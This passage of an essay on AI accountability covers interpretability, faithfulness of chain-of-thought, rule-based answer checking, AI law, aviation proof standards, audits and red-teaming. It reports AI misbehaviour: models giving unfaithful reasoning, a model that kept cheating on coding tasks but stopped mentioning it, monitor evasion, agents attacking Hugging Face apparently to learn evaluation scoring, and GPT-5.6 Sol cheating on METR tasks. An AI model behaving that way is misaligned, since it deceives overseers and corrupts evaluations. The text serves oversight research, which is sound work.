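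An extracted program can also be exact but hard to understand. Without the simplification stage, the program for adding the last five numbers in a list contained constants such as 198 and 483 with no clear purpose. With it, the program stored five numbers and added them.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extended program extraction to small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The method first translates the whole network into a RASP program, then deletes every part that makes little difference to the output. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a text, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

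Extraction depended on the network having learned a general method. Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs shorter than 50 items and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Some networks handled the longer inputs, and the researchers could extract programs for all eight algorithmic tasks where this happened and for 9 of 14 artificial languages. They could not extract a program for any task on which the network failed with longer inputs. A failed extraction from a small network may therefore be a warning that the network relies on shortcuts.

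Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. This may be good enough for research, but suppose a benefits office kept using the network and filed the program as its explanation. In 100,000 cases, up to 10,000 of the network's decisions could differ from the program's, and the explanation for those would be wrong. Replacing the network with the program would be safer. Auditors could then treat the program like any other written software, and somebody would have to approve its rules.

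Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone could express a whole language model as a simple program, because its training data are too varied. They consider it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, such as continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

### How far interpretability reaches in current language models

For larger models, researchers usually recover a set of labelled "features" rather than a program. A single unit in a language model tends to respond to many unrelated things, so they train a second network to imitate one layer of the model using units that are rarely active. These units are the features, and researchers label each one by summarising the texts that activate it. The labels therefore describe the second network, and an analyst who relies on them has to trust that this network matches the model.

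Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much these descriptions change when someone rewords a sentence. They used five small open models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer and compared the 20 most active features before and after the rewording. When a language model paraphrased the whole sentence, only about 2 to 11 of the 20 features in the worst-affected layer remained among the most active, depending on the model and the type of imitation. In their illustration, an auditor sees features for growing a pathogen and would block the request. After a small rewording, the features suggest workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

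Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2, the smallest of them, changed its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases when Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym. They also proved limits on how far the imitation of each layer could differ from the original, and they believe these are the first formal guarantees of this kind for language models. The limits were loose, especially in later layers. Retraining one imitation with verification in mind reduced its proven limit by about 90 per cent, but they could still guarantee only 2 or 3 of the 20 features under rewording. They have not yet been able to combine the limits for each layer into a guarantee for a whole model.

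Other researchers are trying to attach guarantees to interpretations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verifiers to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, that provably account for it across a continuous range of inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes that anyone who extracts a mechanism from part of a transformer should publish a certificate with it. The certificate records the data they used, the size of the mechanism's error, how much of the behaviour it covers, and fingerprints of the files. An auditor could then see how much of the model an explanation leaves out.

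In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of a much larger model, Claude. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise its main finding as being that the model can report part of the activity in its middle layers. The comparison is with people, who can describe only a small fraction of their brain activity. If the comparison holds, investigators may learn to read the part of Claude's activity that corresponds to deliberate thought, but they would still have to establish how much of a decision came from the rest.

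In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow, and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. For the largest models of 2026, investigators can use interpretability to find leads, such as a feature that was active just before a harmful answer, but manufacturers cannot yet use it to produce a list of the model's premises that they could sign.

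### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read it, and it looks like the list of premises and steps that an auditor wants. Researchers have to test by experiment whether it is "faithful", meaning that it reflects what drove the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude on multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, the correct answer to every example was option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one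 mentioned what had caused the bias.

Later models write out much longer reasoning, but it still often omits what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an auditor should not treat detail in a model's reasoning as evidence that it is faithful.

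Another kind of experiment changes the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably had little effect on it. How much models depended on their written steps varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks studied, larger models depended on them less.

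This dependence on the task is grounds for some optimism. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that merely rationalises an answer from reasoning that the model needs to reach it. A model can answer an easy question without writing out any reasoning, so any that it does write may have played no part in the answer. When a problem is too hard for that, the model has to do some of its reasoning in the text. On such problems, the models they tested could hide their intentions from a monitor only with considerable help, such as detailed instructions written by people.

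As models improve, they can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Training can also change what they write. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. If a regulator fined developers for incriminating reasoning, transcripts might therefore show fewer signs of misconduct while becoming less reliable as evidence.

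In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. This weakens any assurance argument that assumes people would notice bad intentions in a model's reasoning. Apollo Research's claim about detecting subversion is one such assumption. Results from an older model cannot support it for Astra, so each new model needs its own test.

### Rationales as evidence of a system's norms

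*Follow the Norm* argues that auditors can use a model's stated reasons even if the model produced them afterwards. In Bovens's account, a forum judges an actor by the explanation the actor offers, since it cannot observe the actor's thinking. A rationale produced afterwards still shows what the model treats as an acceptable reason, and an auditor may be able to trace that to the training data.

In the paper's experiment, the researchers trained two versions of each of three open models. They trained one on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating that originally came from online discussions, and the other on the same rules after GPT-5 mini had rewritten them to break the norms. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In one type, a personal assistant discovers that its user is hiding something, such as an addiction, from a partner, and it must either conceal the secret or reveal it. The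 models trained on the rewritten rules justified their choices with self-interested reasons, such as avoiding consequences, far more than the original models did.

Because training was the difference between these versions, the result shows that rationales carry information about training. However, some of what the models learned may have been a writing style. The norm-breaking scenarios were 2.3 times as long as the others and used a vocabulary 3.9 times as large, and the rewritten rules were full of self-interested language that the models could copy.

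In the experiment, the actions models chose diverged systematically from the reasons they gave, so a model's stated reason is poor evidence of why it made a particular decision. A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, could also suppress the self-interested reasons or bring them out. A developer could therefore pass an audit by adding a paragraph to that prompt, so an auditor needs to see the prompt and test the model without it.

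The comparison with Bovens is also less close than it looks. A minister who gives parliament a false reason can be questioned about it, caught in a contradiction and forced to resign, which gives her a motive to be accurate. A model faces no comparable consequences. I think rationales are best treated as survey data. If an office collected 10,000 of them before and after an update and found that references to the claimant's interests had halved, it would have good reason to ask the developer what had changed. But no claimant could learn from those rationales why the office had refused her.

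METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced a similar limit in August 2026 when it investigated the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. It established that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded more tentatively that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how an evaluation was scored. Records of messages and actions can show fairly firmly which agents took part and in what order events happened, but investigators have to infer the agents' purpose from text the agents wrote, which may not faithfully reflect their reasoning.

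### Making the decision pass through written rules

If nobody can recover a model's reasons, an organisation can require each answer to follow from reasons that people have supplied. Amazon sells a service for this, Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that run language models on its cloud, and made it generally available in August 2025.

The customer first uploads a policy document. Language models translate it into variables and logical rules, which the customer can edit and test. Later, when a chatbot answers a question about the policy, language models translate the question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and claims, which are what the answer asserts. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical formulas, then compares the claims with the rules. The customer receives the premises, the claims, the relevant rules and a verdict. The main verdicts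 are:

- valid, if the claims follow from the premises and the rules
- invalid, if they contradict them
- satisfiable, if they could be true or false depending on facts that are missing
- impossible, if the premises or the rules contradict each other

Suppose a council gives a heating grant to people aged 66 or over whose household income is below $1,500 a month. The rule is:

Eligible ↔ ( Age ≥ 66 ∧ HouseholdIncome < 1500 )

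A woman tells a chatbot that she is 70 and has a pension of $1,200 a month, and asks whether she qualifies. The chatbot says yes. She has not mentioned her husband, who earns $900 a month, so their household income is $2,100 a month and she does not qualify. The verdict on the chatbot's answer depends on how the service translates her message.

| Premises in the translation | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
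| Age = 70, HouseholdIncome = 1200 | Eligible | Valid |
| Age = 70 | Eligible | Satisfiable |
| Age = 70, HouseholdIncome = 2100 | Eligible | Invalid |

The first translation treats her pension as the income of the whole household. The solver reasons correctly from this false premise and approves a wrong answer. The second translation correctly represents what she wrote, and its verdict should prompt the chatbot to ask who else lives with her. The third would be possible only if she had mentioned her husband's pay.

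Amazon tries to catch such errors by having several language models translate the same text and returning no verdict on validity if too few of them agree. This helps with careless slips, but the models may all make the same natural mistake, such as reading "my pension" as "household income". Amazon also advises customers to describe each variable carefully, because the models rely on these descriptions when translating. If the council had described HouseholdIncome as "the claimant's monthly income", the council would be responsible for the error.

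Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is its own figure for the best case. Even at 99 per cent, a council that checked 500,000 answers a year would get about 5,000 wrong verdicts. Accuracy on another customer's policy is also weak evidence of accuracy on the council's, since the difficulty depends on how people phrase their questions and how clear the rules are.

The service still supports accountability in a way that a chain of thought can't. If the council later demands its money back, the woman or her adviser can read "HouseholdIncome = 1200" in the record and see which premise was false, without knowing how the chatbot works internally. The verdict also follows from the recorded premises by rules that anyone can reapply, whereas the steps in a chain of thought may have had no effect on the answer. But the service only reports its verdict. The council's own software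 decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or pass the case to a person, so the council has to record that choice as well.

Someone also has to choose the logic, which Pearce raises as a further difficulty. Suppose the grant also excludes anyone with savings above $10,000, and a claimant who meets the other conditions says nothing about savings. In classical logic, her eligibility is undecided. A logic with defaults allows conclusions that later facts can overturn, so the council could presume that she has no such savings and pay her until it learns otherwise. The choice of logic therefore determines whether she has heating in the meantime. Pearce observes that most work on logic-based AI leaves this choice to the user and calls that a serious drawback for accountability. The council should therefore have to defend its choice of logic as it would defend the income limit.

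Some rules also contain words that no solver can apply. If the council may waive the income limit in cases of "exceptional hardship", the formula needs a variable called ExceptionalHardship, which must be set to true or false for each claimant. If the language model sets it while translating her message, the decision again depends on a judgement inside the network, even though the record shows a formal proof. The council could instead have a caseworker set the value and sign a reason for it. This would be slower, but the claimant could then question a person about the part of the decision she is most likely to dispute.

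## Auditors, regulators and courts

A claimant who disputes a caseworker's reason for refusing her a hardship waiver needs a forum that can require the council to justify the refusal. Premise 1 depends on such a forum existing and being able to apply the standard in a specification. Legislators have begun to create forums for AI, but so far have given these forums mostly the right to see documents.

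### What AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public bodies use to decide who receives benefits. The provider of such a system must prepare technical documentation before putting it on the market. Annex IV requires this documentation to include the design specifications, the general logic of the system and its algorithms, and the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.

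These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses, such as benefits and hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Cars and aircraft have their own safety legislation, so most of the Act does not apply to them directly.

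Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a formal specification. A provider can satisfy Annex IV of the Act in ordinary prose, however loose. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 concerns annual independent audits. An auditor needs a standard to measure a company against, but that standard can be a policy the company wrote in prose.

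Of these provisions, Annex IV's requirement to document assumptions comes closest to premise 2. But the documentation goes to the authorities, and the public has no right to read it. For most of the listed uses, providers also assess their own compliance without an outside body. Article 86 entitles a refused claimant to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which may not be enough to reveal a false assumption.

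The logging duty has gaps too. The Act prescribes the contents of logs in detail only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A benefits office could log every decision and still leave out the version of the rule behind it, which *The Missing Layer* identifies as the first thing an investigator needs. The Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, though other laws may require longer. Robodebt ran for about four years before the Australian government conceded that one of its debts was unlawful. An office that kept logs for only six months would have deleted most of the evidence by then.

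### What a proof counts for in aviation

Aviation regulators have settled how much testing a proof can replace, a question that AI laws leave open. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for approval. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, and the most demanding level covers software that could cause a crash. At that level, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, test the code against the requirements, and measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercised.

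A supplement, DO-333, sets out when formal analysis may replace some reviews and tests. Formal methods remain optional, so even aviation does not require a formal specification. A developer who chooses them must use a notation with exact mathematical meaning and a sound method, one that never reports a property as true when it might be false. The developer must also state and justify every assumption behind the analysis.

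Testers might check the guard that keeps a drone inside its 60-metre fence at 59, 60 and 61 metres and at a few hundred other distances. A proof covers every distance, so the developer can drop many of those tests. But the tests would also have revealed code that no requirement called for, because tests derived from the requirements would not have reached it. DO-333 therefore requires other evidence that the requirements are complete, that the analysis covers them all, and that the code contains no extraneous functions or unintended flows of data. Gathering this evidence should reveal extraneous functions such as a maintenance mode that lets a technician's laptop drive the motors. Some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory, since a proof about code depends on a description of the processor, which may be wrong.

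This gives a regulator something definite to enforce. If a developer replaced a test with a proof, the regulator can ask which objective the proof satisfied and what it assumed. The AI Act does not specify which tests a proof could replace, so a company that submitted one would have to negotiate its value case by case.

DO-178C starts from the requirements that an aircraft's designers give the software engineers, which is a limitation in cases like the Warsaw accident. The A320's software did what those requirements said, so even a flawless proof under DO-333 would not have revealed a problem. The standard is also hard to apply to a trained network, because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

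### VIPER, a chip sold as proven

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for jobs in which a computer fault could kill people. The chip was deliberately simple and halted whenever it detected an error. A 1988 publication described it as the first commercial microprocessor with "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

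Brock and Hunt (1991) quote that claim in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, a review commissioned by NASA. RSRE had described the chip at four levels of detail, from a list of what each instruction does down to a circuit of logic gates. Justifying the claim required a proof that each level agreed with the one above it.

| Comparison | What people had done |
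|---|---|
| Instructions with the sequence of events that carries out each one | A complete formal proof |
| Instructions with functional blocks, such as the arithmetic unit and the memory | A formal derivation of what the blocks do for each instruction, but no finished comparison with the top level |
| Blocks with logic gates | Simulations that RSRE designed to cover every case, using test inputs from a hand-written program |

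Avra Cohn, a researcher at Cambridge, did the formal work in the first two rows. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn warned that the completed proof established rather little. The same expression stood for the arithmetic unit at both levels, so the proof did not cover any arithmetic. Brock and Hunt concluded that there was too little evidence to claim that anyone had proved the gate-level design correct.

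The specification also left out behaviour that a buyer would care about. It did not cover what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond in time. For addition, a programmer would want to rely on a statement such as:

¬Overflow → int(c) = int(a) + int(b)

Here a and b are the 32-bit patterns that the chip adds, c is the resulting pattern, and int converts a pattern into a positive or negative whole number. Brock and Hunt found that nobody could derive this from VIPER's formal specification, which defined how the bits combine but never connected them to signed numbers. A programmer therefore could not use the specification to prove that a program added two numbers correctly, even though the specification was not wrong.

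Cohn's proofs revealed small errors in the two most abstract descriptions of VIPER, but none of these errors appeared in the finished chips. Manufacturing had begun before the proof work, and the manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents. The proofs were therefore about descriptions that did not match the chip, which undermined VIPER's advertising.

In 1991 Charter Technologies, a British company that had licensed VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the ministry had misrepresented the chip's correctness. According to *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and colleagues had predicted in 1987 that the nature of mathematical proof would be disputed in court. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) traced the controversy to a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. Cohn took it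 to mean a sequence of valid steps in an explicit logic. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded in a foreword to the NASA review that the formal proof was incomplete, but he was confident that the design was correct because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips.

Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no judge had to decide which kind of proof a customer was entitled to expect. *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof* (MacKenzie, 2006) cites a message of 5 June 1991 titled "VIPER Lawsuit withdrawn".

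VIPER shows the value of auditable specifications but offers little evidence that the forums using them work well. RSRE had put the design in the public domain and written its upper levels in logic, so outsiders could establish exactly how far the proof went. Lawrence Paulson's *Michael John Caldwell Gordon* (2018), a memoir of the Cambridge computer scientist whose software Cohn used, recounts that she wrote her critique out of exasperation with the marketing. The overstatement became public knowledge, but the only party that sued over it could not afford to continue the case.

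Cohn wanted anyone who calls a device "verified" to name the levels of description that the proof connects, which would have left less to argue about. Her proofs also assumed that nobody reset the chip in the middle of an instruction and that the memory never timed out. A formal theorem states such assumptions as conditions, but an advertisement can easily omit them, so a seller should have to repeat them there.

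### DNA software and audits that comply

When a standard is vague, reviewers cannot pin down an overstatement as Brock and Hunt did. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied this problem in probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use to interpret DNA, including mixtures from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio:

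LR = P(DNA results | suspect contributed) / P(DNA results | an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample as if it is not. The ratio depends partly on the laboratory analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture.

A laboratory must do its own tests of the software before using it in criminal cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits. ASB 018, a standard from 2020, governs them. The researchers found five reports from four laboratories in a public repository. The reports cover 2016 to 2024 and all concern a program called STRmix. The researchers listed everything the standard says laboratories "shall" do, interpreted each requirement as generously as they could, and looked for a passage in each report that might satisfy it. On that reading, all five audits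 could count as compliant.

They then compared the reports with the aims of the standard, ASB 018, which envisages tests of the whole process, including the analyst. Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors instead of having analysts estimate it. In one of New York's audits, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several of the resulting ratios wrongly pointed away from a real contributor.

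The standard also includes the term "predetermined specifications", but no clause requires a laboratory to write any. The reports described good results with words such as "high" and "close". Maryland's audit found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed as expected. None of the five reports called an error unacceptable or used the errors to rule out any type of sample. Some relied on trained analysts to notice mistakes but did not test whether analysts could do so.

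Such audits affect trials. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court treated a program's compliance with relevant standards, including those of ASB 018's publisher, as a reason to admit its results. In two other federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, the courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits set by the laboratories' own studies. The judges could apply those written limits without understanding the statistics.

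The study cannot show how common the problem is. STRmix's makers say 91 American laboratories use it, so five reports must be a small fraction of the total. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's contains a claim to comply with it. The researchers read the reports generously to find out what the wording permits, so a strict assessor might have failed some of them. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases that involve this kind of software. The point about the wording still holds, because anyone can check that the standard lets a laboratory "address" accuracy without saying what level of accuracy is sufficient.

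A formal rule could close that gap. With invented limits, it might read:

∀s [ InRange(s) → ( FalsePositive(s) ≤ 0.01 ∧ FalseNegative(s) ≤ 0.05 ) ]

For every type of sample within the laboratory's declared range, the software may wrongly implicate people at most 1 per cent of the time and wrongly clear them at most 5 per cent. Maryland's worst results would have required the laboratory to remove those types of sample from its range. The laboratory could not avoid the rule by declaring a tiny range, because it could then use the software only on samples within that range.

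The laboratory would still need to run enough tests to support its figures, because the formula does not guarantee that it has. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures to measure these errors. If each mixture is one independent trial, the true error rate could be as high as 16 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even with no errors in all 17. With New York's 40 mixtures, the figure would be about 7 per cent. The standard requires "sufficient" studies, and a forum could reasonably insist that the laboratory do this calculation before calling its studies sufficient.

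### What auditors need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for the companies that build the most capable models. Several of its authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. Most of the paper's conditions would apply equally to an auditor working from a formal specification.

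Auditors first need access to information that companies keep private, including the model's internals, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. A specification reduces how much they must see, but they still need some access. For example, an auditor checking whether a car can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs the manufacturer's test results, including any it would prefer to withhold.

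Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. With a cryptographic proof of which model is running, such as FlashProve's, auditors would no longer have to take the company's word on that point.

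Independence is harder to secure, because companies usually choose and pay their auditors. Some of the genotyping reports carried the copyright of STRmix's developer, and one opened with a memo stating that the developer had submitted the audit's summary and data. The proposal would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one, and impose a waiting period on staff who move between auditing and industry. It also recommends looking urgently for other ways to pay for audits. Auditors should also be free to set their own criteria, even when the specification is formal, because an auditor who may only check compliance with the company's specification could not report that it omits the main danger.

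An auditor also needs the logicians and domain experts that validation requires, as well as people who understand trained models. Few firms employ all three, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

They propose that each audit finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails, because an AI company may change its model within days of an audit. This suits formal specifications particularly well, since software can monitor many of the conditions if they are already part of a specification. A finding that the drone stays inside its fence would lapse if its maker fitted a faster motor. Without such conditions, a company audited annually could cite a favourable report for eleven months after it stopped being true.

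Finally, a bad audit must have consequences for both the company and the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Cockburn, a manager at the British firm Synoptix, suggests in *Accountability Is A Design Property* (2026) that regulators presume against the supplier or operator when evidence is missing. Without such pressure, companies may neglect even compulsory work. Cockburn cites research that found only 25.6 per cent of the digital health technologies in use at NHS organisations were fully assured, although the health service has standards requiring it.

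### Compliance as a shield

Like the makers of the tumour detector, a company that has followed an approved specification can tell anyone it harms that the system performed as promised. The more exact the specification, the easier this is to prove. A formal specification might therefore protect the company better than a vague one, and leave victims worse off than if a court had asked whether the company took reasonable care.

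A regulator's approval of a specification can prevent injured people from suing over its flaws, as American law on medical devices shows. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue under state law over the safety of its design, because the federal regulator had reviewed and approved the device in detail. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that departs from what the regulator approved.

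A forum can hold authors to account for the specification itself, and courts often do. American product liability law separates manufacturing defects, in which an item departs from its intended design, from design defects, in which a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Proof that a car followed its specification is a good defence to a manufacturing defect claim but no defence to a design defect claim. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an industry cannot set its own standard of care. A single company has an even weaker case for being judged only by a braking rule it wrote itself.

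A new European directive on product liability covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, much as Cockburn recommends for regulators. But the company is not liable if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements.

That defence complicates the proposal by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that regulators should set the values in RSS. If the law required every manufacturer to assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, a manufacturer could use the defence against the woman who braked at 10 to avoid a child. She would have to sue the regulator instead, and public bodies are often hard to sue over the rules they make. If the law set 8 only as a minimum, the manufacturer could have assumed 10,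 and the defence should fail. Regulators who want companies to remain accountable for their specifications should therefore set minimum standards, let each company choose the final values, and require it to justify them.

The reply also depends on evidence of how the rule was chosen. A court can judge the choice of 8 much better if a record shows who proposed the figure, what measurements they had, and which alternatives they rejected as too expensive or too slow. Annex IV's requirement to document the rationale for design choices could produce that record, if companies write it before the accident and courts can obtain it.

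Cockburn observes that litigation is often out of reach for people harmed by AI systems, and proposes specialised bodies, similar to employment tribunals, that could order disclosure, call on independent technical experts and require a company to correct its system. A claimant who has lost $200 a month cannot hire a logician to show that the council's income rule is badly written. A tribunal with its own expert could examine the rule once and order the council to change it, which would help everyone the council had refused for the same reason.

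## Formal specification compared with red-teaming, evaluations and safety filters

Most AI developers appearing before such a tribunal would bring test results instead of a formal specification. They could say that a red team had attacked the system, that the system had scored well in evaluations, and that a filter screened its answers. Premise 6 is that these safeguards cannot support accountability on their own. Whether that is true depends on what a good result from each safeguard establishes and what a forum can learn from the records after a failure.

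### Red-teaming

A red team hired to test a council's benefits chatbot might spend two weeks trying to make it reveal other people's records. If the team succeeds, it gives the council the messages it sent and the replies it got. This is strong evidence because the council can send the same messages again and check the result. If the team fails, the council learns only that this team could not find a way with the access and time it had. Tests in English also provide little evidence about how the chatbot treats claimants who write in Polish.

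Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, report that AI red teaming has no agreed scope, structure or criteria. They also think that most teams start too late and focus too narrowly on the model. Military red teams existed to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, so Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to begin before the system is designed and to include people from outside the technical staff. One question they propose for that stage is what the system must never be allowed to do, and the answers can be used to draft a specification.

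A red team's report is more useful to a forum if it shows what the team was asked to do. Cybersecurity teams agree on "rules of engagement" before they start, which typically set out the systems they may attack and the methods they may use. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) recommends the same practice for AI because it makes both sides accountable. It cites a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported a preparation stage before the attack. Without a record of that stage, a tribunal cannot tell whether the team left the council's payment system alone because it was secure or because nobody had asked them to test it.

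Majumdar and colleagues also want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix has caused no new problem. A record of these steps shows who knew about a hazard and when, which was the decisive question in the Robodebt inquiry.

Companies do not yet rate the seriousness of findings in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale for flaws that would help someone carry out cyberattacks. The scale comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Assessors give each flaw 0 to 3 points on four questions: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the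 scale before then. Assessors answer the first question by comparing the flaw with other tools available at the time, so anyone who cites a score will have to give its date, because the same flaw could score 2 this year and 0 in 2028.

### What a run without failures establishes

If testers draw an evaluation's tasks at random from the situations in which the system will be used and find no failures, they can estimate an upper limit on how often the system will fail.

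Suppose the system fails with probability p in each trial, and the n trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Three thousand trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the system fails at most once in 1,000 trials. For small n, solving the first equation directly is better. For Maryland's 17 DNA mixtures, this gives a limit of 16 per cent.

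The rule shows why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby give the usual target for critical systems as less than one failure in a billion demands. If the target is one failure per billion hours, testers need 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one machine running continuously, or 34 years for 10,000 machines.

Cars have an easier target, because it is set by the death rate of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a maker needs 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement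 to about 435 million miles, because the upper confidence limit on the death rate after one death in n miles is roughly 4.7/n.

The derivation multiplies the same probability n times, so it depends on two assumptions. One is that the trials are independent. If 1,000 test questions are 100 questions worded ten ways each, and all ten wordings succeed or fail together, then n is 100 and the limit is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

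The other assumption is that p stays the same during the test and afterwards. If RAND's hypothetical fleet gets new software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles. A month without deaths then supports an upper limit of about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, some 150 times the human rate. The maker can combine the months only by assuming that no update made the cars more dangerous, and someone should have to sign that assumption, like any other premise.

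A failure rate estimated from random tests does not apply to attackers, because they choose their inputs. If a payment system goes wrong on one message in a billion, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a thief who discovers that message can send it every day. Hours of red-teaming therefore cannot be converted into a failure rate.

### The specifications inside evaluations

To score an evaluation, testers must decide what counts as success, and that decision is a specification even if nobody calls it one. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much can depend on that decision (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and METR calculated its time horizon in three ways.

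| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

If a model solves four tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three, its score is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the cheated tasks are excluded and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The choice of rule had a much larger effect on METR's estimate because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, and that excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks.

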